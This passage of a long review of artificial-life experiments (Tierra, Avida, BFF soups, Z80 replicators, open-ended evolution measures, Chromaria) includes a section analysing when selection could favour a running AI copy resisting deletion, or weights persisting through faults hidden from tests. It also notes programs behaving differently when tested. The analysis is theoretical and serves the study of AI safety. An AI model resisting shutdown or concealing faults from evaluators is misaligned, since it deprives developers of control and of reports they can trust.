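$$1=\lambda_A^{-5}+\lambda_A^{-10},\qquad 1=\lambda_B^{-1}+\lambda_B^{-2}$$

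Multiplying B's equation by $\lambda_B^2$ gives $\lambda_B^2=\lambda_B+1$, so $\lambda_B=(1+\sqrt5)/2$, or about 1.62. A's equation is the same with $\lambda_A^5$ in place of $\lambda_B$, so $\lambda_A$ is the fifth root of 1.62, or about 1.10. A takes five rounds to grow as much as B grows in one.

| After round | Living A programs | Living B programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 13 |
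| 10 | 3 | 144 |
| 20 | 8 | 17,711 |

The first B dies eight rounds before the first A, and by the time the first A dies there are 48 times as many B programs.

B beats A because its offspring start copying sooner. Dying young does not help B, since it would grow by a factor of 2 instead of 1.62 if it never died and kept copying itself every round.

### When a longer life pays

*Between semelparity and iteroparity* (Hughes, 2017) recounts the ecologist Lamont Cole's finding that a species that breeds once and dies could increase its numbers as fast as one that breeds every year by having one more offspring per litter. Likewise, a program that copies itself twice and dies leaves two programs, as does one that copies itself once and survives.

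This was a puzzle, because breeding repeatedly is more common in nature than breeding once. Later ecologists solved it by taking account of the fact that adults and young often die at different rates. Let $c$ be a newborn's chance of surviving to its first breeding and $p$ an adult's chance of surviving to its next. If an organism has $b$ offspring each time and may live on, its line grows by $cb+p$. One that has $b'$ offspring and dies grows by $cb'$. These are equal when

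$$b'=b+\frac{p}{c}$$

If a parent's chance of survival ($p$) is 0.9 and a newborn's ($c$) is 0.1, the parent's chance to live on is worth nine extra newborns. Selection therefore favors a longer life when established individuals are much more likely to survive than new ones.

Texas Tech University's lecture notes *Patterns of reproduction* explain that low adult survival often favours early breeding, while high adult survival often favours delay if fertility rises with age. Guppies in Trinidad fit this pattern. When researchers moved them from pools with predators that eat adults to pools without such predators, the fish rapidly evolved the life history of guppies that had never faced them. A program could similarly benefit from waiting to copy itself if it used the time to collect resources that let it make more copies later.

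Crowding also affects which type wins, as Dańko, Burger and colleagues (2018) describe in *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence*. If crowding kills all ages at the same rate, the type with the highest growth rate wins. If it only kills the young or reduces births, and the population has a stable mix of ages, the type with the most expected lifetime offspring wins.

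In the first case, B's numbers hold steady when each program has a 62 per cent chance of surviving a round, because $1.62\times0.62$ is about 1. At that survival rate, A's numbers fall by about a third per round.

In the second case, suppose that half of all newborns find no space and everything else survives. An A and a B each leave one surviving offspring on average, so they tie. Any drop in population breaks the tie by letting the survivors multiply again, which Dańko and colleagues note favours the shorter-lived type.

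If A lives longer and makes a third copy in round 15, its growth factor in unlimited memory rises only to 1.13, so it still loses to B. When memory is full and only newborns can be turned away, A wins because it gets three chances to place an offspring and B gets two.

Added danger that programs can do nothing about either makes no difference to which program wins or favours copying early. Suppose that every program, whatever its age, also has a 10 per cent chance of deletion each round. Where crowding kills all ages alike, this lowers A's and B's growth by the same proportion, so the winner does not change. Where crowding affects only newborns, the longer-lived A can now expect to make 1.15 copies in its life and B 1.71, so B wins again.

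Avida is close to the first case, because a newborn replaces the occupant of a cell regardless of the occupant's age. Tierra is even worse for long-lived programs, because its reaper mostly removes the oldest. An experimenter who wanted durable individuals could instead protect the programs already in memory and reject newborns.

### When genome and body are the same memory

In Tierra, an organism's instructions are both its genome and its body, whereas an animal's genome is only a small part of its body. Ray therefore compares his organisms to the RNA world, a stage of early life in which RNA molecules may have served as both. If an adult's code changes, its later offspring inherit the change, so Dawkins's point that an organism cannot pass on changes to its body does not apply to the organism's code.

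A Tierran organism has a processor, the numbers in its registers, a place in memory and a position in the reaper queue, as well as its code. Its offspring receive a copy of only the code. After the reaper kills the organism, that individual no longer exists, but a copy of its code may remain in the soup without a processor.

An organism can also survive without passing on its code. Once a hyper-parasite has captured a parasite's processor, the parasite is still alive by Tierra's rules but no longer passes on its own instructions.

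A parasite's code persists through its host's copy procedure until the parasite meets a hyper-parasite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Godfrey-Smith's classification, in which a scaffolded reproducer is something that another entity reproduces or that is copied as part of a larger unit. His examples are viruses and chromosomes. A bacterium is a simple reproducer because it uses its own machinery. Tierra's parasites fall somewhere between the two, since each uses its own processor to run its host's instructions.

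### What would the replicator be for an AI system?

Developers copy most parts of an AI system, so these parts are scaffolded reproducers too. In a system built on a language model, at least four things could be the replicator. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds. The system prompt is text the model receives before a user writes anything, and it tells the model how to behave. The codebase is the software around the model. The design is the plan and training method that developers reuse for later models.

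| Candidate replicator | How it persists | What deleting one running copy destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers store a file and load it onto many machines | Nothing heritable, if the file remains |
| System prompt | Developers store it centrally, or a running agent carries and edits its own | Nothing heritable if stored elsewhere, but the whole variant if the agent has the only copy |
| Codebase | Developers copy and modify a stored version | Nothing heritable, if the stored version remains |
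| Design | Developers build new models from it | Nothing heritable |

The choice of replicator affects whether selection would favour a running copy that resists deletion. Suppose that resisting raises the copy's chance of survival by $p$, but also raises by $q$ the chance that developers withdraw every copy of the variant. Let $v$ be the number of further copies of the variant that would come from this running copy if it survived, and $V$ the number that would come from all the others. Resistance then spreads only if

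$$pv>qV$$

This is a version of Hamilton's rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as $rb>c$. A behaviour that lowers an individual's fitness by $c$ and raises a relative's by $b$ can spread if their relatedness $r$ is high enough. Exact copies of a variant that competes with other variants have an $r$ of 1, so selection can favour a behaviour that destroys one copy if the others gain even slightly more fitness than it loses. Biologists disagree about how widely the rule holds, and this simple form assumes that effects on fitness add together.

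For weights in a central file, $v$ may be zero, because developers make new copies from the file and not from the running copy, which is like the DNA in the chicken's wing. Resistance then gains the variant nothing, and the variant could lose all its copies if resistance alarms developers. Even if $v$ were 1 and resistance were certain to work, the variant would gain one copy but lose an expected 10 when $V$ is 1,000 and $q$ is 1 per cent. Selection would therefore favour running copies that accept deletion.

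Now suppose an agent edits its own prompt, and successors inherit that prompt only if the agent is still running when they start. Successors also inherit prompts in one market experiment with language-model agents. Before its first successor starts, the agent has the only copy, so $V$ is zero and anything that keeps it running long enough to pass on the prompt is an advantage. Backing up every prompt would remove much of that advantage, provided developers also started successors from the backups of deleted agents.

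Anything an agent learns and keeps in notes is also lost with the agent unless a successor receives the notes. Similarly, immune cells that recognise an invader multiply and improve within one body, but those improvements are lost when the body dies.

Accepting the deletion of one copy is also different from accepting the retirement of the variant. If weights are the replicator, selection favours whatever makes developers keep and reuse them. That could be good work or faults that do not show up in tests, much as Ofria's organisms slowed down when he tested them. A running copy might shut down without resistance and still behave in ways that protect the weights from replacement.

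The replicator can be smaller than any of the four candidates. If developers regularly copy useful modules between codebases, a module can outlast every program that has contained it, as a short stretch of DNA outlasts the chromosomes that carried it.

A new model trained to an old design is not an exact copy of its predecessor, but selection does not need exact copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which individuals of size 0.75 have three offspring that average 0.85, and individuals of size 1 have four that average 0.9. If the two sizes are equally common among the parents, the average size rises from 0.875 to about 0.879, even though offspring resemble their parents only slightly. Selection on designs could work in the same way, and it would not favour running copies or sets of weights that preserve themselves.

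Developers may also keep or scrap a whole group of cooperating agents based on how the group performs. The group is then an interactor, and agents could help it survive by shutting down when they are no longer useful.

### Must selection produce individuals that care about themselves?

Dawkins argues in *In Defence of Selfish Genes* that feelings and calculation are irrelevant to whether something is selfish or altruistic in his sense. An oak tree, which has no emotions, would be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so cast less shade on the saplings around it. Selection might favour this if the saplings were its close relatives.

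Selection for survival doesn't necessarily produce individuals that care about their own survival. It keeps whatever code leads to more copies, and a program can leave more copies by copying itself early and then dying, as type B does. Even when selection favours staying alive, a program may do so through a fixed habit, without caring whether it survives.

The usual reply is that individual survival is often a means to copying, since a program deleted before its first copy leaves nothing. The mathematics in Dańko and colleagues shows how much survival is worth. When lifetime offspring number is the right measure of fitness, the strength of selection on surviving age $a$ is

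$$\sum_{x=a+1}^{\infty} l(x)\,m(x)$$

with $l(x)$ and $m(x)$ standing for survival and offspring, as in Godfrey-Smith's growth equation. The sum is the number of offspring still to come. For the original type A, it is 2 until the first copy in round 5, then 1 until round 10, and zero afterwards. Selection protects an individual while it has copies left to make, which for many organisms is most of their lives.

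Evolution can also put such protection inside the individual. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selector" for an internal mechanism that rejects a harmful action before it kills the organism. For example, an animal that dislikes bitter tastes spits out a poisonous berry instead of dying from it. Heylighen thinks animals' values grew out of mechanisms like this. An animal can prefer safe food without any idea of death, so a vicarious selector does not amount to a self-preservation goal, but it shows how selection on copies can produce individuals that actively avoid harm.

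Heylighen argues that language models have no survival drive, because they produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts instead of maintaining themselves. This is a reason to doubt that today's models acquired such a drive the way animals did, but it doesn't rule out their acquiring one in another way. He also holds that models absorb human values from their training text, and people write a great deal about wanting to stay alive. His argument is weaker still for agents bred so that their prompts or notes are passed on only if the agents survive, since that would recreate the link between staying alive and being copied that gave animals their drives.

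## Can self-replication and competition for survival arise without being programmed?

Tierra and Avida both started with a hand-written program that copied itself, so neither can show whether copying and competition would begin without one. Other researchers have started from random numbers or random code, and in many of their experiments, replicators appeared and began to displace everything else.

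### Barricelli's numbers and Pargellis's Amoeba

The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first experiments of this kind in 1953 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, on a computer with about 5 kilobytes of memory. His world was a row of 512 cells, each either empty or holding a positive or negative whole number. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, rebuilt the system at a workshop and set out its rules:

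1. A number $n$ copies itself into the cell $n$ places away, to the right if it is positive and to the left if it is negative.
2. If that cell already held another number $m$, then $n$ makes a further copy $m$ places from where it started. It continues like this until it lands in a cell that was empty or tries the same cell twice.
3. If different numbers try to copy into the same cell, a collision rule, which Barricelli called a norm, settles what goes there. One norm leaves the cell empty. Another can put in the sum of the two numbers, which acts as a mutation.

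A number on its own makes one copy per generation, so it moves along the row without multiplying. If a 4 lands on a cell that held −3, it leaves one copy there, four places to the right of its starting cell, and another three places to the left of its starting cell. Numbers therefore multiply only by interacting with other numbers. Starting from random arrangements, Barricelli got groups of numbers that reproduced together, which he called symbioorganisms. He also reported parasites that could reproduce only near a host, and groups that repaired themselves after damage.

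Barricelli had built copying into his first rule, but the organised groups arose unplanned. In a world with a single norm, one simple symbioorganism would take over and the row would settle into a repeating pattern. He kept the row changing for longer by using different norms in different parts of it, or by letting parallel worlds exchange segments. Ashford and colleagues point out that he lacked the resources to test his claims rigorously, and that the outcomes depend critically on the norms.

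In 1996, A. N. Pargellis described Amoeba, a system whose programs were made of assembly-like instructions instead of numbers, and measured how likely replicators were to arise in it. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues write that Amoeba's replicators either appeared by chance in the random starting code or arose through later mutations of imperfect replicators that had appeared by chance. They also report that two-instruction replicators often took over in the modified Core War that Rasmussen and colleagues built. A more complex replicator that the experimenters added by hand made copying errors and eventually died out.

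### Random programs joined in pairs

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, most of them at Google, wanted to see whether random programs could produce replicators by rewriting one another. They used BFF, an extension of a minimal programming language called Brainfuck. Its ten instructions move two pointers along the memory, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and form loops. Code and data share the same memory, so a program can overwrite itself as it runs. The experiment works as follows:

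1. The software fills 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long, with random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions.
2. In each round, or epoch, it pairs programs at random and joins each pair end to end.
3. It runs the joined string from the first byte, for at most 8,192 steps.
4. It cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup, with whatever changes they have made to each other.

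In most runs the software also mutated bytes at random, at a rate of 0.024 per cent. It never scored a program, and it never added or removed one. If a program $S$ copies itself over its partner $F$, the result is

$$S+F\rightarrow 2S$$

Every successful copy therefore destroys another program. The soup's size is fixed and programs can overwrite their partners, so programs are removed even though there is no reaper.

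Replicators are hard to recognise one by one, because the working part may be only a few bytes long and may copy itself to a slightly different position. The researchers instead looked for a change in the whole soup, using a measure they call high-order entropy:

$$\text{high-order entropy}=H-\frac{K}{n}$$

Here $H$ measures how varied the individual bytes are, $n$ is the length of the soup and $K$ is the length of the soup's shortest description, which they estimated by compressing the soup. A random soup has varied bytes but hardly compresses, so the two terms nearly cancel. A soup full of copies of one program can also have varied bytes, but it compresses well, so the difference is large.

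They also gave every starting byte a label, which programs copied along with the byte. The soup began with about 8 million labels. Without a takeover, the number settled at around 3 million. In a takeover, it fell suddenly and a few labels came to dominate. In one run, they used the labels to trace the first replicator to epoch 2,355. It could not tolerate zeros, and after a period of "zero-poisoning" a different family of replicators took over.

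The researchers ran each of these versions 1,000 times:

| Starting soup | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random, without mutation and with a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random, with mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22% |

The short runs tested whether the replicators had been in the soup from the start. One hand-written replicator took over only about a fifth of the time, partly because in half its pairings its partner's code ran first and could destroy it. If replicators that arose by chance did equally well, three takeovers in 1,000 short runs would mean that roughly 14 of the soups contained one early on, far too few to explain a takeover rate of 40 per cent. Because takeovers were just as common without mutation, the researchers concluded that replicators arose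 mainly from programs modifying themselves and one another.

Whether replicators took over depended heavily on the programming language. In a variant of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, they took over in nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none did, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator, but still none arose by itself. When they added a replicator by hand, it often took over quickly, so these soups could sustain replicators even though they had not produced any.

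### Interaction spreads replicators, but chance can find them

Two years later, some of the same researchers reconsidered their explanation. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a new test that can detect a single replicator even if it dies out before spreading. The test runs a program beside random bytes, then runs the resulting copy beside new random bytes, and continues for five generations in several parallel lines. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are reliably preserved.

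They then compared the paired soup with simply generating programs at random:

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| BFF programs running in pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions BFF writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
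| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Pairing programs outperformed random bytes by a factor of about six when all byte values were equally likely, but did worse than random bytes drawn in better proportions. The result was similar when programs were mutated gradually. When each byte had a 1 per cent chance of changing, roughly the rate in the paired soup, the search needed 440 million programs with all values equally likely and about 1 million with the best mixture.

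However, the researchers included the value 64 in the best mixture because it can set the two pointers exactly one program length apart, so that a copy lands in the right place. Their results show that program interaction is not an unusually good way to find replicators, and that a search that looks random can depend heavily on what people choose to include in it.

Replicators still need interaction to take over the soup, because programs that mutate separately cannot overwrite one another. When Knierim and colleagues limited programs' ability to build new strings by joining copied pieces, replicators still appeared but did not take over. Either mutation or interaction can therefore produce the first replicator, but competition begins only when replicators can spread by replacing other programs.

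### Replicators that also solve problems

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when programs also benefit from doing something useful. They filled 524,288 programs, each 32 bytes long, with random machine code for the Z80, a real microprocessor. They spread the programs over 32 grids and gave each grid a polynomial to compute, such as $n^2+n$.

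Before a program could interact with a partner, the software ran it alone on three inputs. If any answer was wrong, the program had a 30 per cent chance of interacting. If all three were right, the chance was

$$1-C\,\frac{k}{512}$$

where $k$ is the average number of steps it took, 512 is the maximum and $C$ is a penalty for long running times, normally 0.3. The software then joined the pair, ran it and separated it, much as in BFF. A program that passed the test got more chances to interact, but it still had to copy itself. This is partly explicit fitness, as in Avida, but with no built-in instruction for reproducing.

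The first successful replicators were chains of paired "load" and "push" instructions. Each pair copied only two bytes into the partner, so a complete replicator filled all 32 bytes and left no room for arithmetic. The number of solved tasks therefore fell as these replicators spread. Replicators built around LDIR, a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory, then displaced them. A working LDIR replicator needs only four bytes, and programs began to solve more tasks once these replicators had spread.

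LDIR replicators also took over when the researchers removed the tests, but more slowly. They survive mutation better than the chains do, so they have an advantage even without a reward for arithmetic. When the researchers disabled LDIR and similar instructions except LDD, which copies one byte at a time, programs evolved loops that repeated LDD. These looping replicators consistently took over when the tests were in place, but without the tests they had not fully taken over after ten million epochs. Removing the tests also removed the penalty for long running times and let every paired program interact, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the tests.

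The penalty had a side effect similar to what happened in Ofria's culling test. One of the processor's registers always held zero during interactions, but during the test it held the input, which was nonzero 15 times out of 16. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to check this register and stop early only when it was nonzero. This saved steps in the test and still let them run long enough to copy themselves afterwards. Like Ofria's organisms, these programs behaved differently when tested, but they were not cheating, because their answers were correct.

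When Cicala and colleagues built copying into the system, leaving all 32 bytes free for arithmetic, programs solved more of the harder polynomials than when they had to evolve copying themselves. The programs that evolved their own copying reached their solutions by more varied routes.

### Programs that pay for every step

BFF programs compete for memory but can use the processor for free, up to a limit. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, made every instruction cost one unit of energy. They started with 16,384 random 32-byte programs in a modified Z80 language and gave each program 24 units per epoch. A program could save up to 255. Paired programs ran at the same time in shared memory, and if their energies were $E_i$ and $E_j$, program $i$ executed the next instruction with probability

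$$\frac{E_i}{E_i+E_j}$$

Energy therefore determined both how long a program could run and how fast it ran compared with its partner.

The researchers added an instruction called STEAL, which took energy from the partner but gave the thief only 80 per cent of it. They calculate that an efficient replicator needs about 11 units to copy itself. If a theft takes 16 units, a program's energy changes as follows over one interaction:

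| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program gains more by stealing its partner's energy than by leaving it alone, whatever the partner does, but two thieves end up with less than two programs that don't steal. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In standard models, cooperation is hard to sustain when agents meet at random and have no memory, yet stealing stayed rare in these soups under the same conditions. Jha and colleagues explain that thieves destroy energy they need for copying, while other programs build up reserves and can outrun them. In one recorded interaction, a program that did not steal stopped a thief partway through the thief's run and overwrote it.

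Jha and colleagues call the programs that do not steal energy "cooperative", but these programs still reproduce by overwriting their partners. The energy they do not take stays with the partner's block of memory, which holds their own offspring after a successful copy. Some of their restraint may therefore help their offspring rather than a rival.

The explanation based on wasted energy also doesn't fit all the results. Jha and colleagues varied how much of the stolen energy a thief received, from 25 to 95 per cent, but thieves averaged 17 to 21 per cent of the population throughout. Their share varied more with the size of the theft, but with no steady trend. It was 31 per cent at 16 units, 8 per cent at 24 and 30 per cent at 64. In a supplementary experiment with different energy rules, where the program with more energy always ran first, thefts of 16 units spread through much of the population.

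A simplified model suggests that timing affects whether thieves or cooperators take over. Thieves took over when reproduction in an encounter depended on the energy gained in it, but cooperators took over when it depended on energy saved beforehand, even though the payoffs were the same. When the researchers then let programs inherit different timing rules, cooperators won as long as mutual stealing did not increase the total energy.

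When energy was unevenly distributed, the outcome also depended on which programs interacted. Populations that mixed at random remained simple and poor in energy, but where programs interacted only with neighbours, complex replicators developed in the energy-rich areas and spread into the poorer ones.

### What the experimenters still had to choose

Cotler and colleagues proved that a world can be able to perform any computation and still be unable to host replicators. To host them, it must at minimum allow some bounded, changing pattern to produce any number of copies that go through the same changes. Replication does not require general computation, since Langton's loops, simple patterns in a cellular automaton, copy themselves without it. But any cellular automaton that can simulate every other automaton of the same dimension, while preserving local interactions, must be able to host replicators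 that also compute.

Cotler and colleagues also distinguish between copying a description and copying the machinery that reads it. A quine, a program that prints its own source code, copies only the description. Programs in a soup are similar, because their machinery is the interpreter, the software that carries out their instructions. Von Neumann's self-copying machine had to build a new constructor for each offspring, but a BFF replicator only has to copy some bytes because the experimenters had already supplied a large part of what replication requires.

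The researchers also supplied some smaller conditions. The four-byte LDIR replicator works because the emulator sets certain registers to zero before each run. The load-and-push chains work because the emulator starts the stack, the area that "push" writes to, at the end of the partner's memory. With other starting values, both replicators would need extra instructions and would be less likely to arise by chance. Cicala and colleagues also let 5 per cent of pairings draw a partner from anywhere in the population. Without any exchange between grids, programs solved nothing harder than first-order polynomials.

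The experimenters did not have to design the replicators or program them to compete. In a soup of fixed size where programs can overwrite one another, a program that does not copy itself risks being overwritten once a neighbour starts copying itself. The experimenters chose these rules but did not plan the pressure to survive that followed from them.

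## Does selecting only for survival and reproduction keep producing new abilities?

Most artificial worlds have quickly stopped producing new abilities, even though the pressure to survive and copy continues after replicators take over a soup. Ray and others had hoped that this pressure would keep producing new abilities for as long as the computer ran, as it seems to have done on Earth.

### Why leave out the goal?

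A search with a fixed goal ends if it reaches the goal, but it may never get there. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that rewarding progress towards a goal can lead a search into dead ends. For example, if a robot in a maze scores points for being close to the exit, it can score well by entering a blind alley that stops just short of the exit. Every step back out then lowers its score.

A system with implicit fitness has no such score to misdirect selection. Each new organism also changes the conditions for the others, as Tierra's hosts and parasites did, so there might always be something new to adapt to.

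Researchers disagree about whether to recognise open-ended evolution by endless novelty or by endless adaptation. A high mutation rate creates new genotypes forever, but nearly all of them are useless, so a good measure has to pick out the useful innovations.

### Counting what lasts

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed measuring how long innovations persist, which they called evolutionary activity. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, attached a counter to every component of an evolving system. A component could be a genotype in a computer model or a family of species in the fossil record. Its counter, $a_i(t)$, goes up by one for every time step that the component exists. If $D(t)$ is the number of components present, or diversity, then the cumulative and mean activity are

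$$A(t)=\sum_i a_i(t),\qquad \bar A(t)=\frac{A(t)}{D(t)}$$

Suppose a soup contains three genotypes that have lasted 10, 50 and 300 steps. Diversity is 3, cumulative activity is 360 and mean activity is 120. If mutations replaced all three with new genotypes, diversity would still be 3, but activity would fall almost to zero.

A useless genotype can also last a long time by luck, so the researchers compared each run with a neutral version, in which births and mutations happen at the same rates but an organism's genotype has no effect on whether it reproduces or dies. They attributed any activity above the neutral version's level to adaptation.

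Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, added a measure of new activity. It counts only components whose activity lies in a narrow band, from $a_0$ to $a_1$, around the lowest level that suggests they are useful rather than lucky:

$$A_{\text{new}}(t)=\frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_{i:\,a_0\le a_i(t)\le a_1} a_i(t)$$

They then sorted evolving systems into three classes. One of their examples was Echo, John Holland's model in which agents gather resources, fight, trade and mate.

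| Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Neutral versions of Echo, and Echo with mutation rates near 0 or 1 |
| Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interactions |
| Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

"Unbounded" here means that the highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time. A finite record can suggest such a trend but can't prove it will continue.

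### Artificial worlds and the fossil record

The 1997 paper compared fossils with two simple artificial worlds, Evita and Bugs. Evita resembles Tierra, but its organisms live on a grid and cannot run one another's code, so copying faster is the only useful change. Most of the improvement came at the start of the run. After that, genotypes kept replacing one another but were about equally good at copying themselves.

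In Bugs, agents feed on blocks of nine cells by moving around a fixed cycle of cells. A longer cycle lets more agents share a block, so evolution lengthens the cycles, but no cycle can exceed nine cells. The population made at least three major improvements in the first fifth of the run and then drifted, as in Evita.

The fossil data came from two databases, one covering 7,111 families of all kinds and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. Diversity and cumulative activity have grown faster than linearly since the Cambrian explosion, more than 500 million years ago, despite mass extinctions. Neither artificial world had any long-term trend. In the 1998 study, Echo never reached the unbounded class either, even when the researchers varied three important settings across their whole workable range.

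These comparisons are somewhat biased against the artificial worlds. Recent rocks have yielded more fossils than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in the biosphere's diversity. Evita's grid also had room for only 1,600 programs, so it could never contain more than 1,600 genotypes. Bedau and colleagues considered whether limited resources explained the levelling-off, but they were confident that larger versions would level off too. They thought the biosphere keeps growing because organisms create new niches for other organisms, which hardly happens in Evita or Bugs. They did not report a run that tested this.

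A grid world called Geb later passed the activity test. According to *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014), it was the first artificial system to qualify as unbounded, and at that time the only one. But critics dispute the test's assumption that a gene must be useful if selection has not removed it, and nobody had claimed that Geb matched nature's inventiveness. Passing the test therefore does not settle whether a system will keep producing new abilities.

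### Did Tierra reach a plateau?

Tierra has the parasites and cheaters that Evita lacks, so it had a better chance of continuing to innovate. Bedau and his co-authors guessed that it would show no long-term trend either, but they did not measure it. Russell Standish later measured the complexity of Tierran organisms by the information they contain, and found that it did not grow as they evolved.

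Ray's results suggest why progress would slow. When his settings favoured small programs, organisms soon became much shorter, but they couldn't keep shrinking because they still had to copy themselves. Parasites and cheaters found ways to avoid some of the work of copying, but these innovations also just reduced the computation that copying required, and Tierra didn't reward organisms for doing anything else.

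The evidence that Tierra plateaus is good but not conclusive, because a run that has stopped producing new forms might start again later. Still, long runs without new forms are evidence against the idea that selecting only for survival and reproduction is enough to keep producing them.

### Stepping stones in Avida

Lenski and colleagues were studying how evolution builds complex features, but their Avida experiment also shows what happens when a complex ability has no useful intermediate steps. They counted how many populations evolved EQU, the hardest of Avida's nine logical operations, when they rewarded different sets of operations with processor time:

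| Operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row covers every way of leaving one or two of the eight simpler operations unrewarded, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved in at least one population in every case, so no single simpler operation was essential. But EQU never evolved when none of the simpler operations was rewarded.

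The populations that could be rewarded only for EQU had more chances to find it by luck. They tried an average of 21.5 million genotypes each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine operations earned rewards. Together they tried more than a billion genotypes, but there are about $5.6\times10^{70}$ possible genomes of 50 instructions.

In one successful population, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Of those 35, 22 were also needed for simpler operations. A single mutation had completed EQU, but only because the organism's ancestors had already accumulated nearly all the parts. In all 23 successful populations, the parent of the first organism to perform EQU could already perform at least four of the simpler operations.

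In the same population, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genotype. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the organism that first performed EQU, it could no longer perform EQU.

None of the EQU-only populations ever performed EQU, so none earned a reward. In effect, they were selected only for copying, and they tended to evolve smaller genomes and shorter generations. The simpler operations brought an organism no extra offspring, so selection did not preserve the code for them. A complex ability that arose by chance would probably not have lasted without a reward either. Of the 23 mutations that completed EQU in the successful populations, 20 would have reduced fitness if EQU had earned nothing.

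Selection for survival preserves an ability only if it helps organisms make more copies of themselves in their world. In Wagner and colleagues' experiment, predators made sensing useful to the prey. In Lenski's experiment, the researchers made logic useful by rewarding organisms that performed logic operations.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding intermediate steps, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps to be useful. That is a good answer for biology, but it means that selecting for survival alone can produce complex abilities only if the environment makes the intermediate steps useful. Their environment rewarded nine operations. Late in the run they traced most closely, the winning lineage could perform all nine, and the environment had no further operations to reward.

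### Requiring only a minimum standard

Experimenters can also set a minimal criterion, a test that an organism must pass before it may reproduce, and treat all organisms that pass alike. This avoids setting a goal without leaving selection to survival alone. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, describe the criterion on Earth as surviving and physically copying oneself, and regard it as just one of many possible criteria.

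Soros and Stanley had proposed in 2014 that open-ended evolution needs four conditions:

- Organisms must meet a minimal criterion that is not trivial, and so must the organism that starts the run.
- New organisms must create new ways for others to meet the criterion, as trees made giraffes possible.
- Organisms must decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world.
- Nothing in the way the system represents organisms may limit how large or complex they can become.

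They built an artificial world called Chromaria to test these ideas. It works as follows:

1. A creature starts at the centre of a white world with coloured borders. It inherits a coloured body and a neural network that controls its movements, both with possible mutations.
2. It has up to 200 time steps to explore, and it gets one attempt to plant itself.
3. The software sorts the pixels of its body, and those in its field of view, into eight colours. It subtracts one set of proportions from the other and adds up the differences. If the total is less than 1, the colours match well enough and the creature takes root.
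4. A creature that takes root joins a queue of parents, which produce offspring in turn. Once the queue holds 100 parents, each new one displaces the oldest.
5. The creature's body stays in the world permanently, so later creatures can plant themselves on it if their colours match.

For example, a body that is half magenta and half blue can take root on a background that is 60 per cent magenta and 40 per cent blue, because the differences add up to only 0.2. An entirely magenta body on a white background has a total difference of 2, so it cannot take root.

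Selection still operates even though no creature has to outperform another to reproduce. The queue has only 100 places, so a lineage whose offspring often fail to plant themselves will eventually lose all its places.

Soros and Stanley compared ten normal runs with ten in which the creatures could not sense one another's bodies. In the altered runs, creatures could match themselves only to the original borders and background. After 50,000 reproductions, creatures in the normal runs had spread over much more of the world and evolved new colours, while those in the altered runs had not. The creatures' paths also varied more in the normal runs. In one world the average variance was 1,273 in normal runs and 380 in altered ones, and in the other 1,579 and 625.

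Soros and Stanley took this as evidence that organisms must create opportunities for one another. The design of the comparison partly explains the result, however, because creatures that can take root in only a few places benefit less from travelling elsewhere. The experiment tested just one of the four conditions, and a run of 50,000 reproductions can't show that new behaviour would keep appearing. The normal runs in the magenta world even tended towards the same pattern, a ring of mostly black creatures around the centre.

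The criterion also has to be about the right difficulty. In the 2016 study, evolution in Chromaria stagnated when the criterion was extremely strict and when the researchers removed it. Populations diversified in an orderly way only between these extremes.

### Mazes and the agents that solve them

In Chromaria, one population created opportunities for itself. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, instead evolved two populations, one of mazes and one of neural networks that steer through them. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), which introduced a later method built on the same idea, gives the two rules:

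1. A neural network may reproduce only if it can solve at least one of the current mazes.
2. A maze may reproduce only if at least one of the current networks can solve it.

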